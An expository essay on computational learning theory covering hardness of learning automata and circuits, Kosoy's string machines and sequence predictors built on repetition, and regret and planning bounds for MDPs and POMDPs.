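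Servedio traces this argument to Valiant's original paper on PAC learning. It applies to uniformly random inputs and to learners with membership queries. Equivalence queries don't help either, since random tests can replace them. The argument also doesn't depend on a rare, specially chosen target. The key is random, so a learner that worked for only a reasonable fraction of the keys would still break the family.

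The difficulty is finding a circuit that fits the data, not getting enough data. Writing down a circuit of 10,000 gates takes about 290,000 bits, roughly 29 per gate to name its type and its two inputs. By the counting bound for PAC learning, about four million examples are enough that any circuit of this size that fits them will probably be at least 95% accurate.

The same barrier explains some of the other results. Servedio reports a proof by Moni Naor and Omer Reingold that very shallow circuits can compute pseudorandom functions if factoring Blum integers is hard. Boolean formulas and expressions with intersection or complement can compute anything these circuits can. Small DFAs can't compute pseudorandom functions, because L* can learn small DFAs. Finding a pseudorandom family that small NFAs can compute would show that NFAs are hard to learn, which is still an open question.

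### Compact automata that remain learnable

Some compact automata are still learnable because queries can test their parts separately.

A residual automaton is an NFA in which each state accepts exactly the continuations that the target accepts after some prefix, so a learner can test a state by querying strings that begin with that prefix. Benedikt Bollig and colleagues used this property in 2009 for NL*, a version of L* that learns residual automata. L* creates a state for every distinct row of its table, but NL* skips any row that it can get by combining other rows with "or".

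In the language of strings whose 20th symbol from the end is 1, the target accepts a continuation after 11 exactly when it accepts it after 1 or after 10, so the prefix 11 needs no state of its own. A complete table would have over a million distinct rows, but only 21 of them need states, those for the empty prefix and for a 1 followed by zero to 19 zeros. NL* guarantees a compact automaton, but the proved bound on its number of queries is polynomial in the size of the DFA, not in the size of that automaton.

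Symbolic automata are compact because they label transitions with conditions, such as "the temperature is above 30", instead of listing every symbol. An extension of L* handles conditions on rational numbers, even though no table could list them all. This works when the automaton has few states and each condition is easy to learn by itself, as a threshold is by binary search. If the conditions could be arbitrary circuits, the earlier barrier to learning would apply, because a three-state automaton that reads a single 128-bit symbol could compute a pseudorandom function.

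A third kind of structure appears in systems made of parallel components. Suppose ten machines with ten states each respond to separate sets of actions. The combined system has 10¹⁰ states, but a learner that knows which actions belong to which machine can learn each machine separately, using only that machine's actions in its queries while the others stay still. A learner can't do this with the intersections of DFAs in Angluin and Kharitonov's proof, because every machine reads every symbol and a rejection doesn't reveal which machine caused it.

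Shared actions make the problem harder, because they happen only when every machine involved is ready. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (Henry, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two machines, one that responds to a, b and c, and another that responds to b and d. At the start, the second machine is ready for b, but the first must do a or c before it is ready. If the learner tries b immediately, the action fails, and the learner learns nothing about the second machine. It has to treat the second machine's response to b as unknown until it finds a sequence in which the first machine is also ready for b.

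Two members of the group had earlier assumed that the learner knows which actions belong to which machine. The 2025 algorithm starts by guessing this and revises the guess when observations contradict it. Labbaf and co-authors (2023) had used a similar method for machines that share no actions, starting with a separate machine for each action and merging machines when a counterexample required it.

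Henry and colleagues tested their algorithm on more than 630 systems. It needed up to 100,000 times fewer membership queries than learning each system as a whole. They also proved that it always finishes with a correct model, but the reduction in queries is an experimental result and depends on how independent the components are.

### String machines

Kosoy's own proposal for a compact language is string machines, a framework based on transducers, which are automata that write output as they read. A string machine is a wiring diagram whose boxes are transducers and whose wires carry strings or states from one box to the next. Its description consists of the diagram and the small tables inside the boxes.

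One of Kosoy's examples is a chain of n boxes that recognizes strings with period n, in which every symbol after the first n equals the one n places before it. The first box checks that the symbols at positions 1, n + 1, 2n + 1 and so on are all equal, and the second does the same for positions 2, n + 2, 2n + 2 and so on. Each box passes the string on unchanged if its check succeeds, and otherwise sends a failure symbol. For bit strings with period 20, each box needs about 60 states, so the chain needs about 1,200. A single DFA would have to store the first 20 bits, which takes more than a million states. Kosoy thinks any regular expression for this language would also be exponentially long.

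A special box called the meta-vertex makes the language more powerful by taking a string machine as one input and running it on the others. *Time complexity for deterministic string machines* (Çataltepe and Kosoy, 2024) uses it to recognize palindromes, which no DFA can do. A transducer reads the string and builds a chain of boxes, one for each symbol, adding each new box at the front. Each box removes the first symbol of its input if it matches the box's own symbol, and fails otherwise. The meta-vertex then runs the chain on the original string. For 110, the first box can only remove a 0, but the string starts with 1, so the machine rejects it. For 101, the boxes remove 1, 0 and 1, leaving nothing, so the machine accepts it.

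Çataltepe and Kosoy conjecture that machines without the meta-vertex recognize only regular languages, and they sketch a proof. They also expect that allowing a limited number of levels of machines building machines yields only context-free languages. This second claim seems doubtful, because a small change to the palindrome machine would let it recognize a string followed by a marker and the same string again, which no context-free grammar can generate. A first transducer would separate the two halves, and a second would build the chain from one half, in the original order, for the meta-vertex to run on the other.

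Their main theorems are about running time, and they use the total length of the strings the boxes read as a proxy for it. For a fixed diagram without the meta-vertex, and under mild conditions on its boxes, this total grows at most linearly with the length of the input. But it can grow exponentially with the number of boxes, because a box may write its input twice. Fifty such boxes in a row would turn one symbol into about 10¹⁵ symbols.

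Çataltepe and Kosoy proved that the total stays polynomial in the number of boxes N if each box multiplies the length by at most a fixed constant, only about log N boxes multiply it at all, and each box adds at most a polynomial amount in N. In a chain of 1,000 boxes, for example, ten doublings multiply the length by only about a thousand. These conditions also apply to machines that a transducer builds for the meta-vertex to run, but a short description does not guarantee that those machines meet them. A tiny transducer could build a chain with one doubling box for every symbol it reads, and running that chain would take exponential time. The theorems also cover only deterministic machines, whereas Kosoy wants hypotheses that can express uncertainty.

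These results are all about running a string machine that is already written down. Çataltepe and Kosoy prove nothing about learning one from data. They note that a chain of boxes can recognize an intersection of regular languages, so there is no need to build the large product automaton. String machines can therefore represent any intersection of DFAs, with a description about as long as those of the DFAs combined. If Angluin and Kharitonov's assumptions hold, no algorithm can learn every string machine in time polynomial in its description length, even if the algorithm can make membership queries and the machines have no meta-vertex.

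Kosoy's test for periodic strings is essentially the check Angluin and Kharitonov use to make a learner's queries useless. The same property that makes the test a good example of a short description also makes the whole class hard to learn. A learnable version of the language would have to exclude some diagrams, and the work on parallel components suggests keeping those where the learner can test each box separately.

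## Predicting sequences built from repetition

In March, July and September 2026, Kosoy published three papers on compact languages that do have efficient learners. These languages express far less than string machines because the only structure they capture is repetition. The learning task is also narrower, since the learner goes through a single deterministic sequence in order and predicts each symbol before seeing it.

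### Few mistakes and little memory

A predictor keeps an internal state, which is a string of bits. In each round it computes a guess from its state, sees the true symbol and updates the state. Let n be the length of the sequence and m its complexity, meaning the size of its shortest description in some chosen language. Kosoy looks for predictors with two properties:

- The number of mistakes is at most m + 1 times a polynomial in log m and log n.
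- The size of the state is at most a polynomial in m and log n, and each round takes time polynomial in the size of the state.

Logarithms here are base 2, so log n is about 20 for a million symbols. A predictor with so little memory can't store the history and has to compress it as it goes. If m grows no faster than a power of log n, the share of wrong predictions shrinks to zero and the total running time is nearly proportional to n.

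Whether a predictor can make few mistakes at all depends only on how many simple sequences there are. By Kosoy's counting criterion, a predictor with the required mistake bound exists exactly when, for some polynomial p, there are at most 2^((m + 1) · p(log m, log n)) sequences of length n and complexity at most m.

Kosoy shows that a small count is sufficient by applying the halving algorithm to the simple sequences, which limits the mistakes to about the logarithm of the number of these sequences. The predictor isn't given m or n in advance, so it starts with an estimate of 1 for each and at least doubles an estimate whenever the sequence reaches it. This adds only logarithmic factors to the bound.

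The proof that a small count is necessary treats the predictor as a compression method. Anyone who has the predictor can reconstruct a sequence from a list of the predictor's mistakes that gives the position and correct symbol for each. For a sequence of a million bits with 20 mistakes, this list takes about 440 bits, so at most about 2^440 of the 2^1,000,000 possible sequences can be predicted with so few mistakes.

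The criterion does not bound computing time, since the halving algorithm may have to count exponentially many candidates. To get fast predictors, Kosoy had to find languages with more usable structure.

### Two short descriptions of one sequence

The Thue–Morse sequence begins 0110100110010110. The symbol at position t, counting from 0, is 1 if the binary form of t contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. Position 6 is 110 in binary, which has two 1s, so its symbol is 0. The sequence never becomes periodic.

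A sequence can be described by an automaton that reads the digits of t and outputs the sequence's t-th symbol. The sequence's automaticity is the smallest number of states such an automaton needs. For the Thue–Morse sequence in base 2, it is two at any length, because the automaton only has to track whether it has read an even or odd number of 1s. The three-state machine for multiples of 3 describes the sequence 100100100….

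A straight-line program describes a sequence with a list of rules, each of which defines a word by joining symbols and words that other rules define, with no loops. For the Thue–Morse sequence the rules are:

> A₁ = 01, B₁ = 10, A₂ = A₁B₁, B₂ = B₁A₁, A₃ = A₂B₂, B₃ = B₂A₂, and so on.

Each word is twice as long as the ones it joins, so A₂₀ has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 symbols. Producing it takes 39 rules, since B₂₀ isn't needed. The size of a program is the total length of its rules' right-hand sides, which is 78 here. A sequence's straight-line complexity is the size of its smallest program.

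If an automaton with m states reads the base-k digits of t from the left, the resulting sequence has a straight-line program of size at most about k · m · log n. Straight-line programs therefore cover these sequences in every base at once. They also cover sequences that no base seems to suit, such as the Fibonacci word, 0100101001001…, which starts from the words 0 and 01 and forms each later word by joining the previous two, the longer one first.

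### The hierarchical dictionary on Thue–Morse

Kosoy's first algorithm predicts sequences with low automaticity when the automaton reads the most significant digit first. The user has to tell it the base. In base 2, it divides the sequence into consecutive blocks of 2 symbols, and also into blocks of 4, 8 and so on, and keeps a dictionary of the distinct complete blocks of each size. It stores each block as a pair of references to blocks half as long.

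To predict a symbol, the algorithm looks at the unfinished block of each size. It finds the largest size for which some block in the dictionary agrees with the part it has already seen. All dictionary blocks of that size that agree then vote for the next symbol. On the first nine symbols of the Thue–Morse sequence, with ties going to 0, it does the following:

| Position | Blocks that vote | Prediction | True symbol |
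|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | none | 0 | 1 (mistake) |
| 2 | 01 | 0 | 1 (mistake) |
| 3 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0110 | 0 | 1 (mistake) |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 01 and 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 01 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 01101001 | 0 | 1 (mistake) |

At position 8, the algorithm predicts a repeat of the only known block of eight symbols, but the sequence continues with that block's opposite. The 1 there rules out a repeat, and the only known block of four that starts with 1 is 1001, so the algorithm predicts the next three symbols correctly. It makes no more mistakes up to position 15.

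The algorithm keeps making one mistake at each power of two, so it makes 20 in the first 2²⁰ symbols. By then its dictionary has 39 entries, which are the 39 rules of the straight-line program.

The algorithm works because the leading digits of t identify the block containing t, and the remaining digits give its position in that block. The state that an m-state automaton reaches after reading the leading digits determines the whole block, so there are at most m different blocks of each size. Within a block, every mistake eliminates at least half of the blocks that voted. Kosoy derives a bound on the order of k · m · log m · (log n)² mistakes for the algorithm, whose state takes about k · m · log m · log n bits.

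### Copying from the past

The algorithm for straight-line programs doesn't need a base. It uses LZ77, the compression method behind gzip and PNG, to split a sequence into pieces. Each piece is either a new symbol or the longest possible copy of text that starts earlier in the sequence. For example, LZ77 splits abababab into a, b and ababab, where the last piece overlaps the text it copies.

Within a piece, the predictor finds every earlier occurrence of the piece so far and predicts the symbol that most often came next. If the true symbol followed none of those occurrences, a new piece begins. Otherwise, the predictor keeps only the occurrences that the true symbol followed. When the prediction is wrong, these are at most half of the total, so each such mistake at least halves the number of occurrences. There are fewer than n occurrences at first and at least one remains at the end of the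 piece, so the predictor makes at most log n mistakes within a piece, plus one on its first symbol. Over m pieces, it makes at most m(1 + log n) mistakes.

LZ77 splits the first 1,346,267 symbols of the Fibonacci word into 29 pieces, so the bound is about 620 mistakes, fewer than one per 2,000 symbols. The number of pieces never exceeds the size of the smallest straight-line program, so the same bound holds when m is the straight-line complexity.

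The predictor stores only the list of pieces, which takes on the order of m log n bits. It counts votes without unpacking the history by using a compressed index that Dominik Kempa and Tomasz Kociumaka published in 2023. As far as Kosoy knows, nobody had used LZ77 for sequence prediction before. Earlier predictors used a related method, LZ78, which can't compress n symbols to fewer than about √n. One of these, from 1992, has a proved bound of order n/√(log n) on the extra mistakes it makes compared with the best predictor that uses a fixed number of recent symbols. Ignoring constants, this bound is over 200,000 for a million symbols.

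### Reading the digits from the right

In *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026), Kosoy turns to automata that read the least significant digit first. The Thue–Morse sequence needs two states in either direction, but for other sequences the direction can change the number of states exponentially. Suppose symbol t is the bit d places after the first 1 in the binary form of t. An automaton that reads from the left needs a number of states proportional to d, because it can find the first 1 and then count d places. One that reads from the right needs on the order of 2^d states, because it can't identify the first 1 until it has read the whole number and so has to store the last d bits it read. In a mirror-image example, reading from the right needs fewer states.

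Positions with the same last digits are evenly spaced. For instance, the positions that end in 01 in binary are 1, 5, 9 and so on. An automaton's state after reading these last digits determines all the symbols at such positions, so an automaton with m states produces at most m different subsequences for each spacing. In the Thue–Morse sequence, taking every fourth symbol from position 0 or 3 gives the original sequence, and starting from position 1 or 2 gives the original with its two symbols swapped. The learning algorithm keeps tables in which it treats subsequences as identical until it finds a difference in the data, and it settles uncertain cases by a vote. It makes on the order of k · m · log(km) · log n mistakes and uses little memory.

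This measure depends heavily on the choice of base. In Kosoy's example, a sequence records whether 2 divides t + 1 an odd or an even number of times. A fixed number of states is enough in base 2, but in any odd base the number needed grows at least as fast as √n. Most applications have no natural base.

### Equations between subsequences

To remove the base, Kosoy describes a sequence by a system of equations. An equation either gives the symbol at one position or says that two evenly spaced subsequences are equal. The equations have to determine every symbol, either directly or by copying from an earlier position. The size of the smallest such system is the arithmetic repetition complexity. For the Thue–Morse sequence, it is at most five at any length:

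- Symbol 0 is 0.
- Symbol 1 is 1.
- Symbol 2t equals symbol t, for t ≥ 1.
- Symbol 4t + 1 equals symbol 2t + 1, for t ≥ 1.
- Symbol 4t + 3 equals symbol t, for t ≥ 0.

This measure is never larger than the number of LZ77 pieces, and is at most about k · log n times the number of states of an automaton that reads base-k digits from the right, for any k. A sequence with a small value on any of the other measures therefore has a small value on this one too, up to logarithmic factors.

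The predictor considers all equations between two subsequences that could have applied so far. Two starting points and two spacings specify such an equation, so there are at most n⁴ of them after n symbols. Each gets a weight of 1 when it first becomes relevant. In each round, the predictor does the following:

1. It predicts the symbol with the most weight behind it. An equation that doesn't determine the current symbol supports every option equally.
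2. When it sees the true symbol, it discards every equation that the symbol contradicts.
3. It doubles the weight of every remaining equation that its own prediction violated.

The prediction had at least as much support as the true symbol, so doubling never adds more weight than is discarded, and the total weight never exceeds n⁴. An equation that is true of the sequence is never discarded, and its weight doubles each time the predictor violates it, so the predictor can violate it at most 4 log n times. For 2²⁰ symbols, that is 80 violations per equation. The Thue–Morse sequence has three equations between subsequences, which allow 240 violations, and one further mistake for each of the five equations brings the bound to 245. In general the bound is of order m log n.

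The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but n⁴ is 10²⁴ for a million symbols, so nobody could run it in this form. Kosoy found no useful bound on its memory use in terms of m and log n, and it is an open problem whether another predictor could achieve one.

### Giving up expressive power to save memory

Kosoy's third paper gets back to using a small memory by restricting the language. It starts from zipline programs, which have the same form as straight-line programs but interleave words instead of joining them. Interleaving 0110 and 1001 gives 01101001. The 39 rules listed earlier for the Thue–Morse sequence produce the same million symbols whether they join words or interleave them.

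In a layered zipline program, all rules at the same depth interleave the same number of words, and that number comes from a fixed list, such as 2 and 3. The complexity m is now the program's width, which is the largest number of rules at any depth. For the Thue–Morse sequence, the width is two. If the list includes 2 and 3, the measure covers automata that read from the right in base 2, 3, 4, 6 or any other base that is a product of 2s and 3s.

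The algorithm for these programs is not given the order in which the numbers on the list occur. It keeps tables for the spacings that different orders would produce and takes a weighted vote over the orders. Kosoy proves that both its mistakes and its memory grow almost linearly with m. However, the number of spacings can grow exponentially with the length of the list. For a million symbols, this contributes a factor of about 500 to the memory bound when the list is 2 and 3, and about 12,600 when it also includes 5.

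With the base, the alphabet and the list fixed, and leaving out constant factors, the five algorithms compare as follows:

| What m counts | Mistakes | Memory in bits |
|---|---|---|
| States, reading digits from the left | m · log m · (log n)² | m · log m · log n |
| LZ77 pieces, or straight-line program size | m · log n | m · log n |
| States, reading digits from the right | m · log m · log n | m · (log m · log n + (log n)²) |
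| Equations between subsequences | m · log n | No useful bound |
| Width of a layered zipline program with r numbers on its list | m · log m · (log n)² | m · (log m + log n) · (log n)^r |

Restricting ziplines to layered ones can greatly increase the size needed to represent a sequence. One example is the sequence whose symbol t is the bit d places after the first 1 in the binary expansion of t. Its straight-line complexity, and so the number of equations it needs, grows no faster than d². But if the only number on the list is 2, Kosoy's comparison with automata implies that the width must grow exponentially with d. She leaves open whether every predictor with few mistakes and little memory must have such a restriction.

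### Why numerical order makes automata learnable

When an automaton reads the digits of t, the sequence it describes lists its labels for strings in numerical order. With three binary digits, symbol 0 is the label of 000, symbol 1 is the label of 001, and so on. Predicting the sequence is therefore the same as learning an automaton from examples in this order. Kosoy's algorithms do this efficiently, even though learning DFAs from random examples is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

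L* has to make queries to compare prefixes, but numerical order supplies these comparisons directly. A numerically ordered list groups strings by prefix, with all the strings that begin with 01 followed by all those that begin with 10. Each block of the sequence therefore gives the labels of every continuation of one prefix, like a complete row of L*'s observation table. When the hierarchical dictionary finds two equal blocks, it can treat their prefixes as the same state.

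This doesn't help an eavesdropper who wants to break RSA. The strings she wants to label are thousands of bits long, and a predictor would have to work through an astronomical number of earlier strings to reach them. She couldn't supply the labels of those earlier strings, because she can label only the ones she made by encrypting a message. The predictor is guaranteed to make few mistakes on the way through the list, but this gives no quick way to label a string far ahead. The standard mistake-bound model is more demanding because an adversary may present the strings in any order.

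Sara Porat and Jerome Feldman had already studied this kind of data in 1991, with an algorithm that learns an automaton from examples in strict lexicographic order. Kosoy points out that this task is equivalent to predicting an automatic sequence, a connection Porat and Feldman did not mention. They proved that their algorithm produces a minimal automaton but gave no explicit bound on its mistakes.

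Seeing the symbols in order doesn't make every compact language efficiently predictable. Suppose a circuit with m gates computes symbol t from the binary digits of t. The circuit can be written down in about m log m bits, so these sequences meet the counting criterion and some predictor makes few mistakes on them. But if one-way functions exist, a small circuit can compute a pseudorandom function, and no fast predictor can do clearly better than guessing on its successive values. Kosoy's languages avoid this problem because any sequence with a short description in one of them must have later parts that copy earlier ones.

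### What counts as structure

The reliance on exact copying also limits the results. Suppose noise flips each symbol of the Thue–Morse sequence with 10% probability. A predictor that had the original sequence would be wrong 10% of the time. LZ77 would split a million of the noisy symbols into roughly 23,000 pieces, because most copies soon reach a flipped symbol. The bound m(1 + log n) then allows about 490,000 mistakes, barely fewer than the 500,000 expected from random guessing.

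Even without noise, a simple rule can produce a sequence with little repetition. Suppose a sequence starts with 20 bits that are not all 0, and each later bit is 1 exactly when the bits 3 and 20 places before it differ. The sequence repeats only after 1,048,575 bits, and no stretch of 20 bits occurs twice before then. Every LZ77 piece is therefore at most 19 bits long, so there are at least 55,000 pieces, and the mistake bound is larger than the length of the sequence. Yet linear algebra can find the rule from the first 40 bits.

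The predictors also take no actions, and their predictions don't affect what comes next. When a reader asked how the LZ77 predictor would do on ordinary text, Kosoy replied that she hadn't tried it, but that the size of the text after LZ77 compression would give a good idea. She expects any decent text predictor would have to model random processes, and regards the deterministic setting as a toy model.

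## From predicting to acting

Unlike the guesses of Kosoy's sequence predictors, an agent's actions affect what it observes next and how much reward it can still get. Acting well can therefore be very hard even when the hypothesis class is easy to predict, although agents in small environments still have strong guarantees.

### Regret in a small world

In a Markov decision process (MDP) with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the agent sees its current state and nothing earlier matters, so a policy only has to map each state to an action. Here, regret after T steps means T times the best long-run average reward, minus the reward the agent has collected.

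Regret bounds for MDPs often also depend on the diameter D. D is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that number is largest. In the machine for multiples of 3, if the agent chooses the bits, it can get from any state to any other in at most two steps, so D = 2.

A well-known algorithm, UCRL2 by Peter Auer and colleagues, works by optimism:

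1. It estimates every reward and transition probability from its counts, with a margin of error for each.
2. Among all the MDPs within those margins, it finds the one that promises the highest average reward, along with the best policy for it.
3. It follows this policy until the count for some pair of state and action has doubled, then starts again from step 1.

If the promised reward is accurate, the agent earns the best possible average; otherwise, it uses the shortfall to correct its estimates. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) gives UCRL2's regret as at most DS√(AT), leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For the multiples of 3, this is about 8,500 after a million steps, less than 1% of the available reward. The paper's polynomial-time algorithm improves the bound to √(hSAT), where h is the most that the choice of starting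 state can change the total reward. This bound is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. h never exceeds D, and for the multiples of 3 it is 1.

These guarantees are vacuous in Kosoy's world of twenty objects with ten states each, which has 10²⁰ states. *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023) restates a lower bound: when S and A are at least 10, D is at least 20·log_A S and T is at least DSA, every learning algorithm has regret of order at least √(DSAT) on some MDP of that size. With ten actions, the smallest diameter the theorem allows is 400, which makes DSA equal to 4 × 10²³. After that many steps, √(DSAT) equals T, so the agent may still have missed a constant fraction of the reward it could have collected. Those steps would take 13 million years at a billion actions per second. UCRL2's bound falls below T only after about 10⁴⁶ steps. This is the worst case,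 and a particular world with 10²⁰ states may be much easier.

### Traps

All these bounds assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives an example where it can't. In one world, action A leads to a state with reward 0 forever and action B to a state with reward 1 forever. In another world, the two are swapped. Suppose the agent picks A with probability p. Its expected regret over T steps is pT in the first world and (1 − p)T in the second, so it is at least T/2 in one of them. More data doesn't help, because the agent can only find out which world it is in by taking an irreversible action.

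A predictor faced with the same two worlds would make at most one mistake. The agent has no useful regret bound for any class that contains both worlds, and AIXI's class of all computable environments contains both. Optimism can make matters worse, since an optimistic agent deliberately tries whatever it can't yet rule out.

Kosoy notes that the problem is especially severe when there are other agents, because they remember what happened. One approach she describes starts from actions already known to be safe. Trying these may reveal that other actions are safe, and trying those may reveal more. The guarantee then compares the agent with the best policy that uses only actions it could discover to be safe in this way. With a rich hypothesis class, though, the agent can usually establish safety only approximately.

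### Hidden passwords

Ruling out traps still isn't enough. For example, suppose an agent faces a lock with a 20-bit password. It enters one bit at a time and sees what it has typed so far. A wrong password clears the entry. The right one opens the lock, and the agent then receives a reward of 1 per step for as long as it leaves the lock open.

This world has a short description, namely the password and a few fixed rules. Its diameter is 39, because an agent that has typed a wrong first bit needs 19 more bits to clear the entry and 20 to enter the password. But the agent can only guess the password, which takes about half a million tries on average, or ten million key presses. With a 100-bit password, the diameter is only 199, but the average number of tries is about 6 × 10²⁹.

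This example is consistent with the tabular bounds because the 20-bit lock has 2²⁰ states, one for each partial entry and one for the open lock. It rules out the kind of bound Kosoy wanted, which would grow slowly with the description length and the diameter. Prediction is again easier, because a predictor that predicts the lock will stay shut until it first opens is wrong at most once, since the entry that opens the lock reveals the password.

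She proposes fixing this by changing the definition of regret. The password is random information that can only be found by brute force, so it seems unfair to compare the agent with a policy that knows it. It might be better to compare the agent with a policy that knows how the lock works but still has to guess the password. She suggests separating these two kinds of information in general by using algorithmic statistics, which splits a string's shortest description into a structured part and a random part. She has not proved a regret bound of this form.

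### Planning among known candidates

An agent that has a complete list of candidate worlds, with a probability for each, still has to find the Bayes-optimal policy. Kosoy points out that when traps are allowed, approximating this policy is NP-hard, even for a small number of deterministic worlds.

A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from. The agent sets each of n switches once, in order. Each candidate world has one hidden condition, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". As soon as a switch meets the condition, the agent enters a state where it receives a reward of 1 forever. If no switch does, it receives 0 forever. Each world needs only n + 2 states.

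Until the agent succeeds, it learns only that it hasn't succeeded yet, so a policy amounts to a list of n settings. A policy that succeeds in every candidate world is a list that meets all the conditions, and finding one is the 3-SAT problem. The argument depends on the traps, because an agent that could start again in the same world would need only two attempts, one with every switch on and one with every switch off. Any condition that fails with every switch on is met when one of its switches is off, so the second attempt would succeed.

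This kind of hardness does not rule out efficiently finding a policy that is good but not optimal. For example, if every condition involves three different switches, setting the switches at random meets seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Kosoy lists the best achievable approximation for Bayesian planning in general as an open problem.

### Worlds made of parts

To get past the 10²⁰ states, an agent needs hypotheses that describe a large world compactly. The main candidates differ in whether planning or learning is the bottleneck:

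| Kind of world | Planning in a known world | Learning an unknown one |
|---|---|---|
| Table of S states | Polynomial in S | Polynomial in S and D |
| Factored | At least NP-hard | Polynomial experience, given a planner |
| Partially observed, in general | PSPACE-hard | At least as hard as planning |
| Partially observed, informative signals | Quasi-polynomial | Quasi-polynomial under one such condition |
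| Regular | Polynomial in the automaton's states | Polynomial if random actions reach and separate the states |

A factored process describes each object's next state with a separate small table. If there are ten actions and each of the 20 objects depends on the action, itself and two others, each object needs a table of 10,000 rows. The whole world needs 200,000 rows, compared with 10²¹ for the full table. Michael Kearns and Daphne Koller showed in 1999 that an agent can learn such a process in time polynomial in the size of the small tables if it knows which objects influence which. Their algorithm relies on a separate procedure for planning.

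That procedure is the weak point. Suppose a world has n switches, which the agent can flip at any time, and some lamps. Each lamp lights up when three particular switches meet its condition, and the reward is the share of lamps that are lit. The description is short, the diameter is small and there are no traps, but finding a policy that keeps every lamp lit would require solving 3-SAT, even if the agent knew the whole world in advance.

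Kosoy has proposed a more restricted language, compositional polytope-MDPs, with two ways of building larger worlds. One puts parts that don't interact side by side, and the other arranges processes in a hierarchy of time scales. Computing the best policy takes time polynomial in the description length, which is one of the four properties she wants a prior to have. In her 2023 overview, regret bounds for the language were still a goal for further research.

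### Hidden states

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a hidden Markov model with actions and rewards, in which the agent sees only a signal that depends on the state. The best action may depend on the whole history, and with two actions and two signals there are about 10³⁰ histories of 50 steps. The agent can summarize a history as a belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given that history. But the size of a grid fine enough to plan over all beliefs grows exponentially with the number of states.

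Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best policy for a known POMDP is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Later proofs extend the result to finding a policy within a fixed error of the best. Learning can't be easier in general, because a planner could simulate the known POMDP and run the learner on the simulation.

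Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, noticed that in some of the hard instances the signals reveal nothing about the hidden state. They therefore required the signals to be informative. For beliefs b and b′, let Ob and Ob′ be the resulting distributions of signals. A POMDP is γ-observable if, for every pair of beliefs,

> ‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ γ‖b − b′‖₁,

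where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. A sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 1/2. The noisy parity machine has γ = 0 until its last step, since both of its tracks emit the same random bits.

In an observable process, the agent can forget its distant past. If it starts from a wrong belief and keeps updating on new signals, its expected error shrinks exponentially. A policy based only on recent actions and signals can therefore be nearly optimal, and the planner can compute one by working backwards from the final step. With O signals, a horizon of H steps and an allowed loss of ε, planning takes time of order H(OA)^(C·log(SH/ε)/γ⁴) for some constant C, which is quasi-polynomial for fixed γ. But the constants in the proof are enormous. At γ = 1/2, the proof's bound on the error takes about 10¹³ steps to halve. In a second 2022 paper, the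 same three researchers gave a quasi-polynomial algorithm that also learns an unknown observable process.

*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) weakens the condition. A process is ρ-decodable if some rule guesses the hidden state from the current signal alone and is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state. At ρ = 1/2, the chance that 20 guesses in a row are all wrong is about one in a million. The agent doesn't know which guesses were right, but it can keep a probability for each possible time of the last correct one. That gives a compact summary of the history even when old events still matter. Planning again takes quasi-polynomial time for fixed ρ. Linear programming finds the best ρ, whereas computing the best γ is NP-hard. Every process is at least 1/S-decodable, because a random guess is right with that probability, but at ρ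 = 1/S the theorem's running-time bound is exponential in S.

Golowich and colleagues proved that planning in observable processes can't be done in polynomial time if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. When K is the largest of S, A, O and H, and γ is fixed, their theorem rules out any running time of K^(o(log K)). The hypothesis is now known to be false, so the theorem no longer shows that polynomial-time planning is impossible. Dobson and colleagues still cited the theorem in November 2026.

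A weaker version of the hardness result probably survives. The proof turns a 3-SAT problem with n variables into an observable process of size 2^O(√n), so a polynomial-time planner would solve 3-SAT in 2^O(√n) steps. The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis are much slower than that. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) recommends falling back on the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, and proves it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε above zero. The paper doesn't discuss POMDPs, but under this assumption the same proof rules out planners that run in time K^((log K)^(1−ε)), which includes all polynomial-time planners.

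### When an automaton summarizes the history

Regular decision processes lie between MDPs and POMDPs in generality. A deterministic automaton reads the history of actions and observations, and its state determines the probabilities of the next observation and reward for each action. The agent doesn't see the automaton's state, but could compute it from the history if it knew the automaton.

*Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Ronca and De Giacomo, 2021) describes an agent that crosses a grid with two rows. In each column, an enemy guards the upper cell with some probability and the lower cell otherwise. When the agent runs into an enemy, every column switches to a second set of probabilities, and the next collision switches them back. For ten columns, the automaton needs 20 states to record the agent's column and which set of probabilities applies.

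Planning is easy once the automaton is known, since its states can serve as the states of an ordinary MDP. To learn the automaton, the agent acts at random and stops each episode with a fixed probability at every step. The recorded episodes then come from a deterministic probabilistic automaton, which a state-merging algorithm can recover if the states are distinguishable enough. The agent solves the resulting MDP and repeats the process with more data.

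The number of steps is polynomial in the number of automaton states, the number of actions, the largest reward and how far ahead the agent looks. It is also polynomial in the inverses of three probabilities:

- reachability, the smallest chance that random actions lead to a given state within as many steps as there are states;
- distinguishability, the smallest difference in behaviour between two states under random actions;
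- the probability of the rarest possible observation.

If noisy parity is hard to learn, no algorithm can do without any of these parameters.

The lock shows how much the polynomial bound depends on reachability. If the agent sees only whether the lock is open, a 40-state automaton can describe it by tracking the position in the password and whether the entry has been correct so far. Random actions open the lock within 40 steps about once in 524,000 attempts, so the bound is still huge. If a light showed after every bit whether the entry was still correct, the same 40 states would form an ordinary MDP, and 21 tries would always be enough. Kosoy, who independently arrived at the same kind of process, calls the reachability condition "clearly insufficiently general" but an interesting starting point.

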